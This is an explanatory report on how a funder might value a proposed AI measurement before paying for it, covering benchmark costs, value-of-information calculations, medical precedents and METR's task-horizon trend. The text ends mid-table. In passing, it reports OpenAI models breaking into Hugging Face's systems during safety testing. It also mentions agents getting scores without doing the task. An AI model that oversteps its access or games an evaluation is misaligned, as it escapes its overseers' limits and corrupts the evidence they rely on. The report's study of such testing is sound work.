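# Estimating the forecasting and decision value of a proposed AI measurement

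## What AI measurements are and who pays for them

An AI measurement is any planned procedure that yields evidence about AI systems, such as a benchmark, a trial with human participants, a survey of experts, or an audit inside a company. Most measurements concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A growing share concern agents, which are models set up to act over many steps by running code, reading files or using websites. Developers measure their models to guide training and to advertise. Forecasters use the results to predict how fast AI will advance, and officials use them to decide what to regulate.

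Charitable funders pay for much of the independent measurement work. Before paying, a funder can try to estimate what forecasters would learn from a result, which decisions it might change, and whether publishing it would speed up development of the ability being tested.

### Benchmarks, capability tests, trials and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by European Commission researchers, describes a typical benchmark as a set of test questions kept apart from the training data, the correct answers, and a metric that reduces performance to a single number. Companies build benchmarks, such as OpenAI's PaperBench, and so do universities and nonprofits such as METR and Epoch AI. Each model gets a score that is easy to compare and publish.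 Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help to determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk.

Running a benchmark costs more the longer the model has to work. The prices below come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

| Benchmark | What one run involves | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
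| GAIA | General assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Seven AI research tasks of up to 8 hours | $140 to $840 (computer rental only) |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

The ranges are wide because models differ in price and because a model's scaffold, the software around it, can raise the cost tenfold. One run is also weak evidence. On one customer-service benchmark, the success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when a model must succeed in all eight runs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project, spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine benchmarks once each, and Hugging Face estimated that running everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000. Developers also pay for repeated runs. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on cutting such runs short, puts one pass of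 the full SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars, and a development cycle can need dozens of passes.

People often cost more than computers. Benchmark builders usually pay experts to attempt the same tasks as the AI, to show what a score means. RE-Bench used 71 expert attempts. METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for expert work in a later study, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, 71 eight-hour attempts would cost about $85,000, a hundred times the computer rental for a single pass.

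Measurements also take calendar time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that estimating how long a task a model can handle takes at least one to two weeks per model in practice. Staff set up access and tune the scaffold on a small practice set. They then launch about 1,000 runs, which should take a day, and check the results for cases where the agent got the score without doing the task.

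Building the measurement is a further cost. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $606,600 for the company FutureSearch to develop one benchmark that tests how well language models forecast geopolitical events. Benchmarks stop being informative once models score near the maximum. One speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* says this takes months for most benchmarks and a year or two for very good ones. A $606,600 benchmark that stays informative for eighteen months costs about $400,000 per useful year, not counting the cost of running models on it.

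A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Some of these evaluations take the form of benchmarks, but their purpose is to judge whether a model has reached a level of ability that calls for precautions. AI companies, nonprofits, contractors and government institutes in Britain and the United States run them, often in the short time before a release.

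Realistic tests can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who heads the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on a market where, he says, the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At those prices, buying twenty for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million before any other expenses. Time can be scarcer than money, and some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that companies now give them days with a new model where they used to get weeks.

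An uplift trial measures how much better or faster people do a task with AI help than without it. Ideally, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI and compare the results. For example, they might test whether a chatbot helps novices carry out laboratory biology or makes programmers faster. These trials estimate AI's effect on people's performance, which benchmark scores don't measure directly.

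METR (2026) calls it "very difficult" to run an experiment that accurately estimates researchers' productivity gain. The available self-reports give gains of roughly twofold and fourfold, but the organisations that collected them attached strong warnings. The main expense of such trials is participants' time. At the same $150 an hour, paying forty professionals for forty hours each would cost $240,000, before recruitment and analysis. A trial also has to finish before the model it studies goes out of date.

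In an inside audit, outsiders examine company material that the public can't see, such as unreleased models, internal logs or training records. They produce a written judgement and seldom a score. In a recent case that came close to an inside audit, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, identifies one of them as Redwood Research, a nonprofit funded by grants.

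The cost of an audit is mostly the salaries of unusually skilled people, and funders tend to cover it by supporting whole organisations. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the grantmaker's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, a sum that covers all of Redwood's research. Funding doesn't secure access, because companies let outside evaluators in voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side".

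### Why philanthropists pay

Developers already test their own models and have more money than any charity, but they also have an incentive to play down risks. Hugging Face observed that the academics, government institutes and journalists who might check the developers reach the limits of their budgets before the limits of their technical skill. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a September 2026 call for people to found AI safety organisations, compares AI with aviation, which has incident investigators, and finance, which has independent auditors.

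Philanthropic money is also partly tied to the AI industry. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations.

Open Philanthropy set out its own reasons in detail in its early 2025 *Request for Proposals* on improving capability evaluations. It began with the disagreement among experts, some of whom expect AI agents to outperform professionals at almost everything soon, while others expect a modest impact in particular areas. In a 2023 survey of machine-learning experts, the median date was 2048 for automating all tasks and 2120 for automating all occupations. A gap of 72 years between two such similar questions suggests that part of the spread comes from how the question is worded. Still,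 if people's views of the danger depend on what they think AI will be able to do, better measurement might settle some of the disagreement.

The other reason was "if-then commitments", in which a company agrees in advance to take a specific action, such as tightening security or pausing training until safety measures are ready, if its models reach a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a company or government has said it will act. If-then commitments appeal to both optimists and pessimists, who can sign the same rule because a sceptic expects the condition never to be met. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

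This arrangement depends on the test's accuracy. If the test misses a dangerous ability, the company carries on as before, and if it raises a false alarm, the company pays for unnecessary precautions. Open Philanthropy thought the tests available at the time weren't ready for this use. A model that failed an easy test probably lacked the dangerous ability, but a model that passed might still be unable to do any harm.

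### What the 2025 call asked for

Open Philanthropy required five things of a new benchmark:

- Relevance to global catastrophic risk. The tasks had to bear on a plausible route to harm on an enormous scale, with AI research ability, cyberattack and the undermining of human oversight among the priorities.
- Agentic tasks, in which the model breaks a complex problem into parts and works through them without human guidance.
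- Construct validity, meaning that the test measures what its makers claim it measures.
- Difficulty. Suitable tasks would challenge world-class experts and take them days or more.
- Good scientific practice, including private test questions that developers can't train on and full documentation of the set-up.

Construct validity is the hardest of these to check. It requires that test scores track performance in the real activity. Open Philanthropy gave examples of existing tests that fell short. Cybench, a set of security exercises, measures a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability but doesn't test whether a model can discover the most valuable unknown flaws. LAB-Bench covers tasks like designing protocols and reading figures, which is not the same as helping somebody through a biology project from start to finish. To address this, Open Philanthropy preferred tasks that are themselves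 bottlenecks in a route to harm and that resemble professional work.

The difficulty requirement reflected how quickly earlier tests were becoming too easy for models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best model score rose from 56% to 87.7%, above the experts' 69.7%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, model scores rose from under 2% when the benchmark was released to 25% by the time of the call.

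The five criteria describe a good benchmark but don't cover who would use its results. Open Philanthropy did not ask applicants anywhere in the call to name a decision that their result would change, or to estimate how much their benchmark might accelerate AI development. It came closest in its lists of open research questions, which include how anyone can be confident that high scores on dangerous-capability evaluations "justify taking meaningful actions on safety", and how to publish results without turning dangerous capabilities into targets for optimisation. It offered both as possible research topics, and applicants who wanted to build a benchmark could ignore them.

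A commenter challenged Open Philanthropy on this point when it announced the call on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter argued that tests like Cybench and RE-Bench don't support any conclusions relevant to decisions, and that the company safety policies that use them are for show. Open Philanthropy's representative replied that such tests are useful if imperfect proxies, that policies and governance proposals already draw on them, and that companies weren't the main audience. The representative conceded that nobody can work out exactly what to do from the results.

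Some evidence supports the funder's side. The British and American government institutes used Cybench and LAB-Bench, which an earlier Open Philanthropy call had helped to fund, when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This doesn't show whether any release or safeguard would have been different without the benchmarks. Decision value depends on that difference, because it is the expected improvement in outcomes when a result changes what someone does.

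### Grant sizes and the calls of 2026

The 2025 call offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant. Open Philanthropy, which supported the FutureSearch benchmark, also recommended $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts who would forecast harmful capabilities, so a survey can cost as much as a test. Support for whole organisations is much larger. By September 2026 Coefficient Giving had recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than twice its support over the previous four years.

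After the evaluations call closed, Coefficient Giving sent later applicants to its general governance programme. The funder came closer to asking about decisions in that programme's most recent call, the *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. It told researchers that a useful test of a project is whether any of its most plausible outcomes "would have concrete implications for strategy or policy". It also asked applicants to identify the main downside risks and weigh them by scale and likelihood. A funder could apply both tests to a benchmark proposal, though neither requires a numerical estimate.

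In its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote that it had seriously considered whether its grants might speed up AI, for instance by "incentivizing benchmark-climbing". It judged the net effect more likely positive, partly because the sums were modest. In the same call, it hoped that published evaluations would start a race among developers to make their models more truthful. Both effects would arise because published scores lead developers to work on whatever is measured. The funder did not estimate the size of either effect, and it has since begun winding down the fund that ran the call.

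Coefficient Giving has not set a date for another governance call and now prefers to seek out projects itself. It also decides quickly. A typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator, and one recent $10 million grant took 12 days from first conversation to approval. Any method for valuing a proposed measurement has to be quick enough to inform such decisions.

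A hard new test of whether AI can do AI research, the ability that headed Open Philanthropy's list in 2025, would inform forecasters, and officials might use it to set a threshold. It would also give developers a public target for an ability they already have strong commercial reasons to improve. Eriksson and colleagues report a common argument that benchmarks influence how companies train their models, and they cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. To weigh the benefit of a sharper forecast against the harm of months of acceleration, a funder needs to measure both on one scale and have some idea of how far to trust the answer.

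## How to calculate the value of information

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing a result instead of before. To calculate it, a funder needs the decision-maker's options, the probability of each possible state of the world, and the loss from each option in each state. The standard early texts are *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, and "Information Value Theory" (1966), by Ronald Howard.

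### A regulator and an imperfect test

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to require safeguards for a new AI model. The regulator thinks there is a 0.20 probability that the model has a certain dangerous capability. If it does, the harm will be 40 without safeguards and zero with them. The safeguards cost 10, measured in the same unit as the harm, such as billions of dollars.

With no further evidence, the regulator compares a certain loss of 10 from intervening with an expected loss of 0.20 × 40 = 8 from leaving the model alone. The second is smaller, so the regulator leaves the model alone.

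Now suppose somebody could tell the regulator for certain whether the model has the capability. The regulator would pay 10 for safeguards in the 20% of cases that need them and nothing in the rest, for an expected cost of 2. The saving of 6 is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. If C(a, s) is the cost of action a when the world is in state s, and E is the average over states weighted by their probabilities, then:

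EVPI = min over a of E[C(a, s)] − E[min over a of C(a, s)]

The regulator picks a single action for all states in the first term and the best action for each state in the second.

A quicker way to get 6 is to multiply the probability that the uninformed choice is wrong (0.20) by the extra loss from that mistake (30). No evidence about the capability can be worth more than this to the regulator. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide to bringing medical tests to market, likewise describes EVPI as an upper bound on what a health system would pay for research on a decision.

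Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a dangerous-capability evaluation is positive for 80% of models that have the capability (its sensitivity) and 10% of models that lack it (its false-positive rate). If the regulator starts with a probability of 0.20 that the model has the capability, the probability of a positive result is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.24. Models with the capability account for 0.16 of that 0.24, so a positive result raises the regulator's probability to 0.16 / 0.24, or about 0.67. A negative result lowers it to 0.04 / 0.76, or about 0.05.

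The table splits each action's expected cost between the occasions when the test is positive and those when it is negative.

| Action | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 6.4 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Require safeguards | 2.4 | 7.6 | 10 |
| Whichever is cheaper after the result | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4 |

A regulator who waits for the result requires safeguards after a positive and leaves the model alone after a negative. The expected cost falls from 8 to 4, so the test is worth 4. Statisticians call this the expected value of sample information, or EVSI. With r for a result and P(r) for its probability:

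EVSI = min over a of E[C(a, s)] − Σ over r of P(r) × min over a of E[C(a, s) | r]

The expected net benefit of sampling is the expected value of the sample information minus the price of the test. It has to be positive for the test to be worth buying. A grantmaker would also have to account for the probability that decision-makers use the result, and for any extent to which the test speeds up AI development.

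### Why a test that can't change the choice is worth nothing

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of someone reasoning alone. (Utility here is cost with the sign reversed.) Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer to act on a probability based on more evidence if a probability based on little evidence is correct relative to that evidence (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Others had reached the same answer, or something close to it, before Good. Frank Ramsey left a proof in an unpublished note, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the theorem in 1954. Good also acknowledged the influence of Raiffa and Schlaifer.

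The proof needs only a table like the one above, with a row for each action and a column for each result. Someone who chooses before the result has to take a whole row, and picks the one with the smallest total. Someone who chooses afterwards can take the smallest entry in each column. The smallest entry in a column is never larger than the entry in the row that the first person picked. Adding up the columns therefore gives, with T(a, r) for the entry in row a and column r:

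Σ over r of min over a of T(a, r) ≤ min over a of Σ over r of T(a, r)

The left side is the expected cost of choosing after the result, and the right side is the expected cost of choosing before it. They are equal exactly when one row has the smallest entry in every column, that is, when the same action is best whatever the result.

A test has no decision value if its result can't change the choice, even if the test is accurate, rigorous and widely read. This is the case of equality, and it matters more to a funder than the inequality does.

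The same test can be worth nothing to the regulator if the prior probability of the capability is low enough. Safeguards are worth requiring once that probability exceeds 10 / 40 = 0.25. Suppose the prior is 0.02 instead of 0.20. A positive result then raises the probability only to 0.14, because most positives come from the many models that lack the capability. The regulator leaves the model alone whatever the result, so the test is worth 0. Perfect information would still be worth 0.6, so better evidence could help. With the same sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall below about 5% before a positive result justified requiring safeguards.

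With a prior of 0.50 and no test, the regulator would require safeguards, which cost 10. A positive result doesn't change that decision. A negative result lowers the probability to 0.18, below the break-even point, so the regulator drops the requirement. The test lowers the expected cost to 8.5, so it is worth 1.5. All of that value comes from the chance of avoiding unnecessary safeguards.

Repeating the calculation for other priors shows that this test has value only when the prior is between 0.04 and 0.60. Its value peaks at 5.25, when the prior is 0.25. A test is most useful to people who are close to indifferent between their options. A funder can often find out whether anyone is in that position by asking officials what they would do after each possible result. If they would do the same thing after every result, the calculation is unnecessary.

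Two tests can be worth something together even when neither is worth anything alone. Suppose the regulator starts from the 0.02 prior and can run two such tests with independent errors. Two positive results raise the probability to 0.57, well above break-even, and the pair is worth about 0.29. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) define a signal's marginal value as the value of having it along with existing knowledge, minus the value of existing knowledge alone. They prove that the marginal value can be any multiple, from zero upwards, of the signal's standalone value. A second test adds nothing if it repeats the first, but may supply the evidence that changes the choice if it is independent. The value of a proposed benchmark therefore depends on what the decision-maker will already know, so a funder has to state what that is.

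### Forecast value and decision value

Funders often pay for measurements without a particular decision in mind. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (*Annals of Statistics*, 1979) starts from the same problem in experimental design. Scientists are supposed to choose the experiment with the highest expected utility, but they rarely know the utility of their results. One solution is to value the information itself.

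Forecast value is how much seeing a result is expected to improve a prediction, whether or not anyone acts on it. The log score is a common way to score predictions. A forecaster who gave probability q to what actually happened scores log2 q, so a probability of 1 scores 0, a probability of 1/2 scores −1, and a probability of 1/4 scores −2. Scores are measured in bits, and doubling the probability given to what actually happened raises the score by one bit.

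A forecaster who believes probability p expects to score −H(p), where H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2 (1 − p). H measures uncertainty. It is 1 bit at p = 0.50 and falls to 0 at either extreme. The forecast value of a test is the expected fall in H:

Forecast value = H(prior) − Σ over r of P(r) × H(probability after r)

At the 0.20 prior this is 0.722 − (0.24 × 0.918 + 0.76 × 0.297), or about 0.28 bits. Statisticians call this quantity mutual information. Amin and colleagues show that it is also the ordinary value of information for someone whose only decision is which probability to announce and whose only loss is the log score. Forecasting value and decision value are therefore the same calculation with different loss functions, and they can rank the same tests quite differently.

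| Prior | Choice without the test | Value of perfect information | Decision value of the test | Forecast value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Leave alone | 0.6 | 0 | 0.04 bits |
| 0.20 | Leave alone | 6 | 4 | 0.28 bits |
| 0.50 | Require safeguards | 5 | 1.5 | 0.40 bits |

Forecasters learn most at a prior of 0.50, where they are most uncertain, but the regulator gains more at 0.20. At 0.02, forecasters still learn a little, but the regulator gains nothing. The forecast value in bits doesn't depend on the stakes. If the harm were 80 instead of 40, a positive result would justify safeguards even at the 0.02 prior, and the test would be worth 0.14 to the regulator, but its forecast value would still be 0.04 bits.

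Measuring forecast value in bits makes it easier to estimate, since nobody has to put a price on a catastrophe, but a funder can't compare bits with dollars or with months of faster AI development. To make that comparison, the funder has to name someone who will use the forecast and say what that person will do differently.

A forecaster with coherent probabilities expects a proposed measurement to change her forecast by zero on average, because her prior is the average of the probabilities that might replace it, weighted by their likelihood. At the 0.20 prior, the test has a 24% chance of raising the probability by 47 points and a 76% chance of lowering it by 15 points, which cancel apart from rounding. People often predict the direction in which a measurement will move forecasts, for example by saying that a new benchmark will shorten timelines. A forecaster who expects this should shorten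 her timelines now.

The expected size of the movement, ignoring direction, is about 22 points here. Larger movements also mean better forecasts under other scoring rules. For squared error, the expected improvement equals the average squared movement, and the test cuts the regulator's expected squared error from 0.16 to 0.09.

A funder can use this to check forecasts before paying for a measurement. The funder asks each forecaster how likely each result is and what probability they would give after seeing it, then averages those probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is. If the average differs from the forecaster's current probability, at least one of their answers is wrong. A funder who disagrees with other people's forecasts may still expect them to move in a particular direction. Someone who believes the probability of the capability is 0.50 should expect the test to raise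 the probability of a forecaster who starts at 0.20 by 13 percentage points on average. Much of the enthusiasm for a new benchmark may come from people who expect it to prove them right.

### Where the theory bends

Good's theorem applies to one person who holds precise probabilities, updates them correctly and can look at the evidence without changing anything else. A published AI measurement can break each of these conditions, and the value of information can then be negative.

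The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public information can hurt everyone who receives it. Suppose two farmers each have a harvest worth 100, and they know that a storm will ruin one of the harvests but not which one. If they agree to split whatever survives, each is sure of 50. But if someone announces which farm the storm will hit before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of getting 100 or 0. The warning can't help either farmer save a crop, so both are worse off if they dislike risk. Under square-root utility, a standard measure of risk aversion, the gamble is worth only as much as a certain 25.

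Agreements about AI could fail for the same reason. Companies that don't know which of them is ahead might all promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, but a public ranking would give the leader a reason to back out. Sceptics are willing to sign if-then commitments because they expect never to have to act, so a test result that arrives before they sign could lead some of them to refuse. In both of these hypothetical cases, the timing of a result can matter as much as its content.

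Publishing a result can also help attackers. If the regulator publishes a positive test before the safeguards are in place, attackers learn which model to use. At the 0.20 prior, the probability of a correct positive is 0.16. If attackers do an extra 25 of damage each time this happens, the expected loss is 0.16 × 25 = 4, which cancels the test's entire value. Keeping the result confidential would avoid that loss but would help outside forecasters less.

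Decision-makers can also misread results. At the 0.02 prior, the right response to a positive result is to leave the model alone. If the regulator instead treats any positive as proof and requires safeguards, the expected cost rises from 0.8 to 1.3, and the test's value falls from zero to −0.5.

Amin and colleagues study a subtler mistake called correlation neglect, in which people treat overlapping evidence as if it were independent. The regulator might read a company's positive result and then a government institute's report based on the same test run. Counting that run twice gives a probability of 0.57 instead of the correct 0.14, and leads to the same unnecessary safeguards. In their model of people who receive advice from an AI system, an informative signal can make decisions worse when it overlaps with what the person already knows. They cite an experiment in which showing AI predictions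 to radiologists worsened diagnoses in some conditions. This error seems especially likely in AI evaluation, because many reports on the same model use the same few benchmarks.

An official may be willing to say only that the probability of a capability is between 0.02 and 0.50. Across that range, the value of the test varies from 0 to 5.25. *Can free evidence be bad* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs, under the plausible existing rules for how such people should choose. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) likewise find that the value of information may be negative under ambiguity, depending on the person's attitude to ambiguity. Reporting a single value would overstate what anyone knows, but a funder can still calculate the value at several priors and see whether the ranking of proposals changes.

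### What happened when medical funders tried it

Medical research is the closest precedent, because public funders there have tried these calculations on real proposals. *Value of Information* (Minelli and Baio, 2015) explains the usual procedure with the example of a cancer screening programme. Analysts first model the unknown quantities, such as how accurate the screening test is and how common the cancer is. They use these to estimate costs and quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). They then find the best policy on current evidence, and vary the unknowns to see how often that policy would be wrong and how much would be lost as a result. The analysis might show, for instance, that the test's accuracy should be researched first.

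Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004), in *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, tried the method on topics that the research programme of Britain's National Health Service was considering, including screening for an eye disease, manual therapy for asthma, and antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections. None of the available topics met all of the pilot's original selection criteria, but the team built a model for each one in time for the funding panels. Each analysis took about six weeks of researcher time, spread over 10 to 12 weeks. The team also found that everyone involved had to be clear early on about which decision the research was meant to inform.

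Six weeks is a long time in AI philanthropy, where Coefficient Giving approved one $10 million grant in 12 days. *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes an American pilot that used simpler models to save time. The researchers worked with SWOG, a large network that runs cancer trials. They estimated the value of nine proposed trials in the short gap between a proposal's final statistical review and the meeting of SWOG's executive committee. Committee members scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, then saw the estimate and scored the proposal again.

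The highest estimate was for a 600-patient trial of treatment for cancers of unknown origin. The trial's evidence was worth an estimated $292,360 per patient, and about 15,400 new patients a year would face the treatment decision, which makes $4.5 billion for each year's patients. The full estimate was about $16.4 billion, roughly 3.6 times the value for one year's patients, because the team counted only ten years of use, discounted future benefits by 3% a year and allowed for the time the trial would take.

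The committee had given this trial a 4.00, the worst score of the nine, and gave it 4.00 again after seeing the estimate. The other eight scores all changed, but Carlson and colleagues found no statistical association between the changes and the estimates. Six scores moved in the direction the estimate implied, but seven of the eight got worse, including those for two trials with positive estimates. The estimates didn't switch any recommendation between approval and rejection, so by the regulator's standard the analysis itself had no decision value in these nine cases, at least at this stage of the process.

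Five of the nine estimates were negative, the lowest at −$2.1 billion. Good's theorem rules out negative values for a single decision-maker who weighs all the costs. They could occur here because a successful trial may lead doctors to adopt a drug whose price exceeds the value of its benefits, which the team set at $150,000 per quality-adjusted life year. Investigators complained that drug prices outside their control lowered their trials' estimates. The team added a second estimate that left out treatment costs, and all nine trials then had positive value. Investigators who study rare cancers objected that population totals put them at a disadvantage, so the team added figures per patient. Both disputes were about whose costs and benefits should count. A grantmaker comparing AI measurements would face the same question if, for example, it had to weigh delays to a company's product against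 a lower risk to the public.

The clinical experts also had trouble saying how uncertain they were about the treatments, so the team had to devise a survey and rely on historical success rates. AI has a much shorter record of comparable cases. In the final survey, 42% of the 12 committee members who answered supported adding the estimates to the review process, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed.

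The British panels reacted similarly. Carlson and colleagues report that the panels found the analyses "interesting and potentially useful" but didn't change their decisions. Some members were unfamiliar with the methods, and others doubted the models.

Wider use of value-of-information analysis has been limited. Minelli and Baio note that NICE, the body that advises the British health service on which treatments to fund, had promoted and used the method for over a decade, while institutions that commission research had used it much less. In 2020 a task force of ISPOR, the professional society for health economics, published guidance for people who fund research or decide which treatments to adopt. Its first report, *Value of information analysis for research decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten, Knies and colleagues, 2020), defines the main quantities and recommends good practice. *A Step Closer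 to Better Research Prioritization* (2020), an editorial on the task force's reports, described the adoption of explicit quantitative methods as slow.

Analysts who use the method often don't calculate the expected value of sample information or the expected net benefit of sampling, the figures that would help a funder choose between study designs. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, a systematic review, found studies that estimated which unknowns mattered most, but none of them reported either figure.

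A more modest use of the method is to decide when to stop collecting evidence. Trial Forge, a project on improving how researchers run trials, publishes criteria for deciding whether to test a trial procedure again. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* adds value of information as a sixth criterion, because the evidence is so sparse that the first five would rarely justify stopping. AI funders could have a similar problem, since there is always some uncertainty that another benchmark might reduce.

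### A firm that measured faster than it changed

Evidence from inside a company shows in more detail what happens after a result arrives. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied micro1, a recruitment firm whose AI agent conducts live job interviews by video. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. Over the same five months, the firm released three changes that could affect the live agent's behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. Nine batches fell between the first and second releases.

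Zhang and Esposito prove a version of the central result for this setting. If a firm can't adjust its repairs to an evaluation's findings, because it has no repair capacity or has fixed its schedule in advance, the evaluation has no gross value and the firm loses what it spent on it. But more capacity doesn't always make the findings more valuable. In their example, one of two components has a fault that costs 10 if left unrepaired, each is equally likely to be the faulty one, and a repair costs 1. Knowing which component is faulty is worth nothing to a firm that can't repair either and 5 to a firm that can repair only one. It is worth only 1 to a firm that can repair both, because that firm would otherwise repair both.

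The long gaps between releases are weak evidence that repairs were scarcer than information at micro1, because a firm that saves up its changes for a few large releases would have the same gaps, and the findings might still have shaped those releases. After the April release, the estimated rate of critical failures rose to a peak of 6.3% in May. Zhang and Esposito interpret this period as one in which the firm had found a problem but not yet repaired it. But the rate began to fall well before the July releases, so something not recorded in the firm's release log was probably changing too.

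It is unclear from the records whether engineers acted on the scores. No entry in the change log cites an evaluation finding, and code changes didn't cluster in the week after reviewers signed off their results. The test for clustering would have detected a real link only 37% of the time, so its result doesn't rule one out. Reviewers' average rating of a test version of the agent fell from 8.5 out of 10 in May to 2.9 at the end of June, and the problem never reached live interviews. This looks like the kind of case where evaluation is useful, but nobody recorded whether the reviewers' scores or the engineers' own testing led the firm to hold the changes back.

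Results can also mislead or go out of date before anyone uses them. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and when the stricter one joined in May, the raw average stopped rising even though the agent was improving. Zhang and Esposito also estimated how long a result stays informative. Suppose uncertainty about the agent's reliability has variance P just after an evaluation and grows by q each week. If the firm cares about a change of size D, the variance reaches D² after (D² − P) / q weeks. For a change as large as the April release, that was about five weeks, though the data were consistent with anything from 1 to 21 weeks. Much of the drift came from a few sudden shifts, so five weeks is only a rough guide, even for micro1.

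A firm or funder can still calculate how much of an improvement the programme must have caused to cover its cost. The reviewers' pay was $7,806 a month. In September, candidates filed about 428 fewer interview-related support tickets than they would have if such tickets had kept pace with technical complaints since May. If each ticket costs the firm $100, the programme pays for itself if it caused at least 18% of that reduction. At $25 a ticket, it must have caused at least 73%. These figures leave out the engineers' time, and the average monthly reduction over the summer was much smaller than September's. Micro1 can't tell from its records what share the programme caused, because it evaluated the only version of the agent in use and had nothing to compare it with.

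## How the task-horizon trend moved timeline forecasts

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to compare AI models of very different strength on one scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Some forecasters published forecasts both before and after new time-horizon results, so readers can see how far the measurement moved them.

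How far a result moves a timeline forecast depends on how much the result changes the forecaster's estimate of some quantity and how sensitive the forecast is to that quantity. Even a precise measurement has little forecast value if the forecast barely depends on the quantity measured.

### From task times to a trend

METR first determines how long people need for each task. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If a task has no usable times, a researcher or outside expert estimates how long it would take. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks have lengths estimated this way.

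Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results. If h is the model's horizon, t is the human time for a task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. The model has even odds of success when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should succeed on 70% of three-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. It should reach 80% only on tasks of about 1.2 hours, so the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

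METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. In March 2025, METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030.

The time horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, not how long an AI works, and models usually finish much faster. The human times are for people new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. METR also warns that a 50% success rate at a given task length doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on each task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and it always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

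### A new set of tasks and a faster trend

In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161. For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

The trend became steeper even though no AI model had improved. On the new tasks, the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considers the new set better overall, but a forecaster who updated on the revised trend was partly responding to METR's choice of tasks.

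| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
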